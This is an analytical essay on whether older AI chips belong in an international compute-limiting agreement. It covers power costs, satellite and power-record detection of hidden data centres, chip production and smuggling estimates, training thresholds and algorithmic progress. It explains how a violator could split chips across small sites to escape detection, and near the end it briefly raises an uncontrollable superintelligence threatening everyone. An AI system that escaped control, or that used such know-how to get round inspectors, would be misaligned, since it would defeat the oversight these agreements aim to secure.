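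According to Nvidia, a server with eight A100s draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, or 0.81 kilowatts per chip. A stock of 10,000 A100s in these servers would therefore draw at most about 8.1 megawatts.

About 3,150 H100s can do the same 16-bit work. Each H100 draws 700 watts, and its share of the rest of the server draws another 575, according to *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024). The total is 4.0 megawatts, half as much. The table extends the comparison to newer chips, with electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, close to Patel and Nishball's US rate.

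| Chip | Number needed | Power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 8.1 MW | $5.7 million |
| H100 | 3,150 | 4.0 MW | $2.8 million |
| B200 | 1,390 | 2.5 MW | $1.7 million |
| Rubin | 780 | 2.0 MW | $1.4 million |

The first three rows cover only servers running at full load. The Rubin row uses Nvidia's figure of 40,000 chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, so it probably includes some other equipment. Patel and Nishball expect 100,000 H100s to use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, about 40% more than the servers alone would use. Adding the same 40% here brings the electricity bill to about $8 million for the A100s and $4 million for the H100s.

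Switching to H100s would therefore save around $4 million a year in electricity. In August 2025 a server with eight H100s cost about $190,000, according to Patel and Nishball, or $250,000 with its share of networking and storage. The owner would need 394 servers, which would cost $75 million alone or $99 million with networking and storage. The savings would take 18 years to cover the cost of the servers alone. Even if the new chips used no electricity, it would take nine years. To recover that cost in five years, electricity would have to cost about 29 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly four times the price assumed here.

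Matching the A100s with Blackwell chips would have cost roughly $70 million, based on a price of about $3.9 million for a rack of 72 GB200s (a version of the B200) with networking and storage.

The electricity to run and cool an A100 costs about nine cents an hour, while the chip rented for around $1.35 an hour in December 2025. If that rent barely covered running costs, as Kshirsagar thought, most of those costs must come from things other than electricity, such as space, staff and maintenance. Rents would have to fall by more than 90% before electricity alone cost more than an A100 earned.

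Electricity is a minor cost in training too. Patel and Nishball calculate that training Llama 3 405B on H100s would cost $29.1 million. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up about a tenth of that. The 10,000 A100s could reach the 10^25 FLOP limit from the earlier examples in about three months, using about $1.4 million of electricity for the servers. That sum would not deter a government from continuing a secret AI project, and many companies could afford it.

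### Owners who are short of power

Companies may retire a chip for using too much electricity, even though electricity is cheap, because they often cannot get a large enough supply at any normal price. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that energy costs are small compared with hardware costs, but that a shortage of grid connections has held AI companies back.

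A company in this position that keeps running an old chip gives up the work that a new chip could do with the same power. The 8.1 megawatts that supply 10,000 A100s could supply about 6,400 H100s, which would do twice as much 16-bit work. The same power could supply about 3,250 Rubin chips, which would do four times as much as the A100s, or 18 times as much with 8-bit numbers. If the company trains its own models and has no other site ready, it would make sense to retire the A100s, even if they all worked and cost nothing to keep.

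The case for replacing H100s with B200s is weaker for a company that rents its chips out. At SemiAnalysis' composite rents for spring 2026, a megawatt of H100 servers brought in about $2,200 an hour and a megawatt of B200 servers about $2,060, even though the B200s did 60% more 16-bit work per megawatt. An owner with a full data centre who made the switch would have spent a great deal on new chips and earned slightly less. That could change quickly if H100 rents fall.

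Companies can also work around a power shortage. According to Ostrovsky, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI developers run their chips below maximum power, partly because of limits on supply. Cutting a chip's power reduces its speed by a smaller proportion, so more chips can share the same connection. Both measures leave more power available for old chips.

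A government with power to spare has much less reason to retire older chips. Running 10,000 A100s takes 8.1 megawatts, which over a year is as much electricity as about 6,600 average US households use. El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at a US national laboratory, needs about four times as much power for its computing equipment, so a country that can run a supercomputer of that class can also run 10,000 A100s.

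An owner who cannot buy new chips doesn't face this trade-off. Chinese companies are partly in this position. Huawei has built a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia on its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Horinger would then have around 100,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the hidden stock in the earlier examples.

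Power becomes a constraint when the stock of old chips is very large. The world's untraced stock is roughly a million H100-equivalents, which would draw about 1.3 gigawatts before cooling if it were all H100s, or 2.6 gigawatts if it were all A100s. The largest AI data centres are only now approaching one gigawatt, so the untraced stock cannot all be running at a single unnoticed site. It must be spread over many sites or partly idle, and most of it probably belongs to ordinary companies that have never published how many chips they own.

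### Waste heat and the search for sites

Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. The specifications for Nvidia's eight-chip B300 server list a power draw of 14.5 kilowatts and an equal heat output (49,476 BTU per hour). Data centres have to release this heat outdoors, using equipment that is visible in satellite images at large sites.

Old chips need more of this equipment for the same computing power. The table shows how much computing power each generation provides for 10 megawatts, on the 8-bit scale that Epoch AI uses for H100-equivalents. It uses the power per chip from the A100 example, so every row except Rubin excludes cooling.

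| Chip | Chips drawing 10 MW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 12,300 | 3,900 |
| H100 | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| B200 | 5,600 | 12,700 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 35,400 |

A site with a given power draw can therefore hold about nine times as much computing power in Rubin chips as in A100s. Old chips are easier to find because they are inefficient, which is a reason to look for them rather than leave them out of the count. New chips get harder to find with each generation, so an agreement would depend more on tracking them from the factory.

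Clymer's satellite-image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed the four below that size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to establish much. A classifier that could spot half of all such sites would miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. The 10,000 A100s come to 8.1 megawatts counting only the servers, which is within this gap, and 11.5 megawatts including everything else, which is just above it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

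AI data centres should be harder to detect below about 5 to 10 megawatts, because cooling towers make economic sense only above that size. The towers on a 10-megawatt data centre stand out because it fits in about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

The number of places to check also grows as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low, because it misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities. Inspectors could search electricity records for loads that stay high day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories can show the same pattern. The US government has identified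 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's help to search these records, which a government that was breaking an agreement would be unlikely to provide.

A stock of old chips split among smaller sites could therefore escape this kind of search even though the chips are inefficient. If the 10,000 A100s were split into ten equal groups, each group would draw about 0.8 megawatts, or 1.2 with everything included, which is well within the range where the classifier found nothing. Public research is also weaker at finding small sites. Epoch AI looks for data centres mainly through satellite images, permits and company statements (*Methodology*), and small sites produce less of all three. Epoch AI warns, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that the many data centres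 below 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute".

Splitting a stock of chips across several sites makes it harder to train one model on all of them, and it also gives inspectors more chances to find at least one site. If each of ten sites had a 10% chance of discovery, independent of the others, inspectors would find at least one of them 65% of the time, though on average they would still find only a tenth of the chips. The discovery would be far more useful if it led to the rest through staff, suppliers or purchase records, and those leads are much easier to follow if somebody has kept a register of the old chips.

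## Estimates of new chip production

In 2025, chip makers sold about twice as much AI computing power as in all earlier years combined. At that pace, any fixed stock of old chips soon becomes a tiny part of the total, which makes this dilution the best-supported premise in the argument for ignoring old chips. But dilution depends on continued production, which an agreement to limit AI might well stop.

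### From revenue to chips

Few chip makers publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number mostly from financial data. For Nvidia, it starts with the quarterly revenue the company reports from AI computing hardware. It splits this revenue among chip models using what executives say on earnings calls, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price.

Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At around $37,000 each, that is just under 300,000 chips. Two of the quarter's three months fell in 2024, so about 200,000 of the chips belong to the last calendar quarter of that year. The table Epoch AI published in January 2026 lists 201,000.

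Epoch AI uses different methods for other companies. Google gets its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates how much Google pays Broadcom (roughly $12 billion in 2025) and what each TPU costs. For Huawei, it relies on analysts' counts, which differ widely. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, possibly because the department counted only chips made entirely in China.

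Companies have occasionally disclosed totals that can be used to check estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, 2.5 million chips, was less accurate. Amazon then disclosed about 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips and quarters span a factor of about two.

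These errors are tolerable in a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, but they are as large as the untraced stock of roughly a million that inspectors would be looking for. The shortfall in Blackwell chips is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and the Trainium2 correction is about 0.7 million. Makers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Intel, Cerebras and Meta's in-house chip programme, could add up to another 10% of the total. Inspectors therefore could not find the missing chips by subtracting the known ones from public production estimates, and would need the makers' own shipping records.

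### How fast sales are growing

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October 2026 it estimated that growth since 2024 had been about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months.

The two figures are compatible because the January estimate fits a single trend to all the data since 2022. That includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply sales by 37.5, an average of 3.3-fold a year. The 2.5-fold rate is the better guide to the near future because it excludes the 2023 surge, which may not recur.

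Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Sales also vary widely from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about twice the world's untraced stock.

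The installed stock can grow at a different rate from sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. If sales kept growing at a steady rate, the stock would eventually grow at that rate too.

### Capacity to run agents

Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, rose 4.6-fold in a year, while rated 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold. Epoch AI measured agent capacity with an index it introduced in November 2026, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

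Newer chips do better on such an index because they have more memory and are connected in larger groups, both of which help in running agents. An agent that works for hours builds up a long record of what it has read and done, and the chips running it have to keep that record in memory and read it to produce each new token. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and an H200 has 141, and the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200. A large model also has to be spread over several chips, which constantly exchange results. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks that connect 72 of them, while a typical Hopper server has eight.

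A fixed stock of chips that started at 5% of the total would fall to 1.1% in a year if measured by agent capacity, or to 1.9% if measured by rated speed. That year included much of the switch from Hopper to Blackwell, so it is probably a poor guide to later years.

### The installed stock by generation

The table adds up the chip sales in Epoch AI's January 2026 data, with Trainium2 reduced to the 1.4 million chips that Amazon disclosed. It covers Nvidia and Google to about the end of October 2025, AMD to September, and Amazon and Huawei to December. The totals include chips that have since been retired.

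| Chips | Physical chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.5 | 6.4 | 37% |
| Nvidia Hopper, including versions for China | 5.9 | 4.6 | 27% |
| Nvidia A100, including the version for China | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e and v7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 13% |
| Older Google TPUs | 3.3 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7% |
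| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4% |

Makers sold only about 9% of this computing power before 2024. A rule limited to Blackwell and the two newest TPUs is attractive because it would have covered half of the world's computing power with a quarter of its chips. But it would also have left out about 8.6 million H100-equivalents, more than 800 times the 10,000 hidden H100s in the earlier examples.

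Epoch AI counts 3.4 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, or around 43% of the world total. If the stock grew from 20 million to about 50 million H100-equivalents during 2026, as recent growth rates suggest, Hopper's share has dropped to about 9% even if every Hopper chip still works.

Volta chips, the V100's generation, similarly fell from 95% of the computing power of Nvidia's installed AI chips in the third quarter of 2020 to 2% at the end of 2024, according to an early-2025 analysis by Epoch AI. Over roughly the same period, the total computing power of installed Volta chips fell by only about a quarter from its peak. Epoch AI calculated that decline, rather than observing it, by assuming that chips last five years on average, a figure it based partly on the Llama 3 interruptions.

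The same analysis found that a generation tends to fall below half of Nvidia's total about four years after its introduction. Hopper took about three, judging by the newer sales data. When Epoch AI instead assumed an average lifespan of three or nine years, the total still grew 2.3-fold a year. Because the total depends so little on how many old chips survive, an inspector can learn almost nothing from it about how many are left.

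Even the number of A100s is uncertain. The early-2025 analysis implies about 2.6 million chips of that generation at the end of 2024, including some 700,000 from before 2022, if its estimate is converted at the A100's 16-bit speed. The newer data show about a million sold since the start of 2022, or 1.7 million if the earlier chips are added. The early-2025 analysis assumed that prices fell 30% a year, and a lower price means more chips for the same revenue. The two estimates differ by nearly a million physical chips from one of the generations that a coverage rule might exempt.

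### Dilution with and without an agreement

Suppose that a million H100-equivalents are untraced out of a world total of 20 million, as at the end of 2025, and that no more go missing. If no chips fail, their share of the total depends only on future production. The table compares this share with the total growing 2.5-fold a year, with constant production of 20 million a year, and with no further production.

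| World production | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total grows 2.5-fold a year | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Constant at 20 million a year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.25% |
| Halted | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches 50, 125 and then 312 million H100-equivalents. Most of the first year's dilution has probably already happened, since the world total was around 50 million by the end of 2026. Constant production of 20 million a year exceeds 2025 sales but is probably well below 2026 sales, so it represents a fairly loose cap.

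Dilution is therefore fastest without an agreement and slower under a cap, and it stops if an agreement halts production. If the cap limited the number of chips instead of their computing power, dilution would be faster than in the table for as long as each new generation outperformed the last. A negotiator who cites today's growth to justify exempting old chips is counting on new production that the agreement may forbid.

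Under a halt, the untraced share could still change for other reasons. If a lack of repairs and spare parts caused 9% of the hidden chips to fail each year, while only 1% of the declared chips failed, the share would fall from 5% to 3.3% in five years. If the parties instead dismantled half of the declared chips, the share would rise from 5% to 9.5%.

Comparing the hidden chips with the world total may also be misleading. If an agreement bans large training runs and the owners of declared chips obey it, the hidden million would be 5% of the world's computing power but all of the computing power available for banned work. Their falling share of the total is reassuring mainly if the worry is that a violator will outcompete everyone else.

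### Whether production can keep growing

Without an agreement, three more years of 2.5-fold growth from the end-2025 total would still require a great deal of money, electricity and components.

Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that computing power grows about 2.2-fold a year, slightly below the recent rate. But AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed a projection that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors.

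If spending levelled off, better chips would still increase the computing power sold by about 30% a year, and the stock would keep growing. The untraced share would then follow a path closer to the one in the constant-production row, even without an agreement.

Electricity is another constraint. When the world total passed 15 million H100-equivalents, the chips alone would have drawn more than 10 gigawatts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips. Going from 20 to 312 million H100-equivalents would take roughly another 80 gigawatts even if every new chip were as efficient as Rubin. Later generations should need less power, but utilities and data-centre builders would still have to add several times the power AI uses now.

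Chip companies also compete for components. High-bandwidth memory was already scarce in 2026, and most advanced AI chips also need CoWoS, a TSMC packaging process that joins the memory to the processor. Because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all draw on these supplies, one company can sometimes make more chips only if another makes fewer. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examines this possibility for H200s made for Chinese buyers. Supply is tighter still for China's own chipmakers, since Huawei relied on imported memory and on processors from TSMC until export controls cut off much of that supply.

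These bottlenecks could help inspectors check how many chips are being made. Epoch AI estimates how much of each component AI chips use by taking its sales figures, shifting them back by the time it takes to make a chip, and converting them into processor wafers, packaging capacity and memory. It then compares the result with the total supply. Inspectors could do the reverse and estimate chip production from the supply of components. If suppliers delivered enough memory for 10 million chips and makers declared only 9 million, someone would have to explain the difference. This would catch undeclared production, but it would not locate chips that had left the factory legally and then disappeared.

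### New chips that go missing

Smugglers have obtained some of each year's production, so the untraced stock has been growing as well. The dilution figures left out this growth.

If a constant fraction *s* of new computing power goes missing, and the total grows by a factor *g* each year, an untraced share that starts at 5% becomes

*s* + (5% − *s*) ÷ *g*^*t*

after *t* years. The second part shrinks towards zero and the first does not, so the share settles at the rate of leakage. On the estimates given earlier, smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock. Since most of that stock is recent, something like 3% of recent production has probably gone the same way. The table shows the position after three years of 2.5-fold growth, for this rate and some others.

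| New computing power that goes missing | Untraced stock (H100-equivalents) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 0.3% |
| 0.3% | 1.9 million | 0.6% |
| 3% | 9.8 million | 3.1% |
| 5% | 15.6 million | 5% |

If production grows fast and 3% of new chips go untraced, the untraced share falls by more than a third while the untraced stock grows almost tenfold. With constant production of 20 million a year, the same leakage would leave 2.8 million H100-equivalents untraced, and if production halted, the stock would stay at 1 million. Fast growth therefore makes the share look reassuring but leaves the most chips untraced, unless somebody tracks them from the factory.

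Smuggling may not continue at the same rate. In January 2026 the United States began to allow case-by-case exports to China of chips up to the H200's performance. IFP estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. These exports could nearly double the computing power that Chinese companies have through official channels and might reduce demand for smuggled chips. However, the buyer named in an export licence may move the chips or resell them.

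Other changes could make ownership harder to track. Until 2026 an analyst could assign every TPU to Google, but Broadcom planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Tracking TPUs would be hard if they were sold to many customers, but not if they went to a few large ones. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, which gained about 530,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2025. Another Chinese maker, Cambricon, has a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, up from about 110,000 sold in 2025, though each is worth about a quarter of an H100. If China joined an agreement, its government could presumably find out who has these chips, but otherwise outsiders would have little information about their owners.

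Newly made chips are also hard to account for while they are on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation, assuming a delay of three months between sale and use. If the delay was six months, the estimate falls to 12 million. Between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents were therefore in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation, which is several times the untraced stock. Most will have reached their buyers, but servers that have not yet been installed are easier to divert than servers in a running cluster, and satellite images and power records do not show them.

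Delay would increase the number of chips inspectors have to find. If the untraced share stayed at 5% while the total grew 2.5-fold, one year's delay would raise the untraced stock from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

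## Models of how much computing power is enough

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. This is their reply to people who expect new chips to overwhelm the old ones. How many unmonitored chips are too many depends on the limit an agreement sets and on how fast better methods let an owner do more with the same chips.

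### What 10,000 A100s can train

An A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them deliver

10,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set compute thresholds. The strictest would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and another would ban it above 10^25. The other two would ban it above 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25. The table lists these limits alongside some existing laws and models.

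| Training run (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Time on 10,000 A100s | A100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring starts, in the strictest proposal | 2 hours | 3 |
| 10^24 | Lowest proposed ban | 9 days | 250 |
| 10^25 | Second-lowest proposed ban; EU threshold for "systemic risk" | 93 days | 2,500 |
| 10^26 | California's threshold for a "frontier model" | 2.5 years | 25,000 |
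| 5 × 10^26 | Largest known training runs in late 2025 | 12.7 years | 130,000 |
| 10^27 | Highest proposed ban | 25 years | 250,000 |

A hidden stock of 10,000 chips is a serious problem under one agreement and almost irrelevant under another, depending on where negotiators set the limit. Whether the chips are one generation old or two matters far less, because the proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,000, while an H100 using 8-bit numbers is only about six times as fast as an A100.

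Untraced chips could still pose a risk even under the highest limit, 10^27 FLOP. About 40,000 H100s, or 4% of the roughly one million untraced H100-equivalents, could reach it in a year. The owner would have to bring them together, though, and a site of that size would be hard to hide.

The two lenient proposals also limit a cluster's speed, so it is possible to act before a run has finished. One requires a licence from 10^17 FLOP per second and bans clusters above 10^19, while the other requires a licence from 10^18 and bans clusters above 10^20. At their rated speed, 10,000 A100s perform 3.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so they would need a licence under both proposals but would not be banned under either. The same number of H100s, running at 8-bit precision, would exceed the 10^19 limit.

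### Why the strictest limit is so low

The 10^24 FLOP limit comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The limit is well below the computation used to train existing models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

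MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits computation. Ideally it would limit what AI can do, but developers only learn that after training a model, when it may be too late, whereas they can measure computation in advance. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. Developers can predict how training computation will affect a model's error in predicting text, but nobody can reliably tell from that error whether the model will be able to do something like AI research. Predictions of this error also assume that methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

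MIRI therefore prefers to err on the low side. It also expects an agreement to take one to two years to come into force, and by then a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model than it would today. It admits that the number is a gamble. Its proposal assumes that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts.

Limits this low are hard to enforce. The proposal allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and MIRI calculates that these would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which implies that the chips run at half their rated 8-bit speed. At that speed, they would take just over a week to pass 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring is supposed to start. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s.

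One reader of MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence, and concluded that any plan should avoid having to enforce a limit that low. If the requirement were that low, counting chips, old or new, would be hopeless.

### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress lowers the computation needed to reach a given capability. Researchers usually express it as a yearly factor. A factor of 3 means that training a model as good as this year's takes a third as much computation next year. The name is slightly misleading, since researchers often count better training data too.

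The usual reference is a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of a factor of about 3 for language models between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability and estimates a factor of about 6, with plausible values from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

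*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing AI capability falls, which is closer to the question an inspector faces. Scher picked a score on a broad index of AI tests, listed the models that had set new records for reaching it with the least training computation, and fitted a line through them. Across different scores, the training computation needed fell each year by a weighted average factor of about 60 and a median factor of 16.

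The individual results ranged from 2 to 30,000, which suggests they are unreliable. In the most extreme case, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach the score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less computation. Grok 3 had probably used a lot of computation for what it could do, since nobody had invented a better way of training in that week.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the results depended on Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Scher recalculated without them and got 44 and 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still thinks the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular tests. But he and Scher agree that 3 is too low for catching up. Scher forecast that matching a September 2025 DeepSeek model a year later would take about 20 times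 less computation, and Shah forecast about 13 times less.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B performed better with roughly a tenth of that. On 10,000 A100s, training would have taken about a week instead of more than two months. However, the newer model writes much longer answers and takes more computing power to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

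Distillation also makes catching up easier. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher. The *Rosetta Stone* analysis leaves out distilled models for this reason, while Scher includes them because followers will use whatever models exist. Scher's choice is better for a hidden stock, because its owner is a follower and many good teachers are free to download.

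In the Epoch AI article, Anson Ho estimates the overall factor at 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence shoddy, including that from Ho's own papers. A factor of 3 is a cautious assumption, and 10 is a reasonable central one. In nearly all the estimates, the requirement falls by at least half each year.

### The dispute over scale

The main challenge to these figures comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy.

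Most improvements were worth less than a factor of 2 each. All of them together, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. The total stayed below 100 even with published estimates for improvements the team could not test.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 3,360-fold total gain. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain works out to a factor of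 about 2.1 a year, and much of it came from spending more on training rather than from frequent new ideas.

The experiments stopped at models of 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and Epoch AI points out that the results must be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out everything since 2023, including the training that produced reasoning models. Ho thinks better data explains much of the rest. Capabilities kept improving in the year before the article even though training computation hardly grew, which is hard to explain if progress comes mainly from scaling up.

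If Gundlach and colleagues are right, owners of small stocks gain much less from new methods than owners of large ones. But any stock large enough to be worth hiding from inspectors is already large enough to benefit from the gains that depend on scale. Ten thousand A100s can perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about three hours, and 50 can do it in 24 days.

The finding matters more for future progress, because some of the best ideas may look unimpressive in small experiments, and researchers barred from running large ones could miss them. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on computing power, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. If so, an agreement that capped training would also slow the decline in its own threshold.

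### Falling requirements against a moving frontier

People who accept all these numbers still disagree about whether an old stock becomes more dangerous.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the limit on computing power has to fall along with the computation needed for a dangerous capability, because the capability stays dangerous when it takes less computation. They call the level at which a method of enforcement stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and argue that the search for hidden sites reaches this point first. The search already weakens below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that needs a cluster of that size today would need 1,000 H100-equivalents in about two years and 100, which would fit in a shipping container, in about four. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, the model would reach those levels in one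 year and two.

Inspections of declared sites would stay effective for longer, since inspectors there watch every chip individually. Control of new production would also last longer, although a very low limit might eventually make secret chip factories viable. Koopmanschap and Barten see a further problem in training methods that need less communication between chips, because an owner could use them to spread one run over many small sites.

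Scher and colleagues similarly argue that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the size of cluster that an agreement must monitor shrinks by two-thirds each year. Their limit of 16 H100s would fall to one H100 in two and a half years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict research as well as hardware, because of both this steady decline and sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the Transformer alone improved efficiency by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. A similar discovery could make an old stock of chips about seven times as useful with almost no warning.

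Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, take the opposite view, that it will probably be enough to govern "the ever-moving frontier", without trying to hold capabilities below a fixed level for ever. They propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove how a chip has been used or block certain uses. They accept that a given capability will need less and less computation, but argue that the same advances usually help larger training runs too. Whoever has the most computing power should therefore continue to have the best models, and can use them to build defences before models with similar abilities spread.

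Much of this argument goes back to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They start from how far training costs have fallen. Teaching a model to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In their model, a developer's money buys computation at a rate that depends on hardware, and the computation buys performance at a rate that depends on algorithms. When either rate improves, two things happen:

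- **Access effect.** A given performance costs less, so more people can reach it.
- **Performance effect.** A given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead.

Suppose a dangerous ability appears at a certain level of performance. The largest developer reaches that level first, a mid-sized company some time later and eventually an individual. By the time the individual does, the largest developer has better models and has had years to prepare. It might, for example, have used those models to find and fix the software flaws that the individual's model can exploit.

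This argument is good for hacking, where defenders can repair flaws before attackers find them, but weaker for biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed. Some dangerous models may also need little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP, which 10,000 A100s can perform in less than a minute and a half. A lead also doesn't help much if the model on the hidden chips is beyond anyone's control. Scher and colleagues consider this the main danger, and they think a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

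### When the legal frontier stands still

The moving-frontier argument assumes that the leaders keep moving. Under an agreement that halts AI development, they have promised not to.

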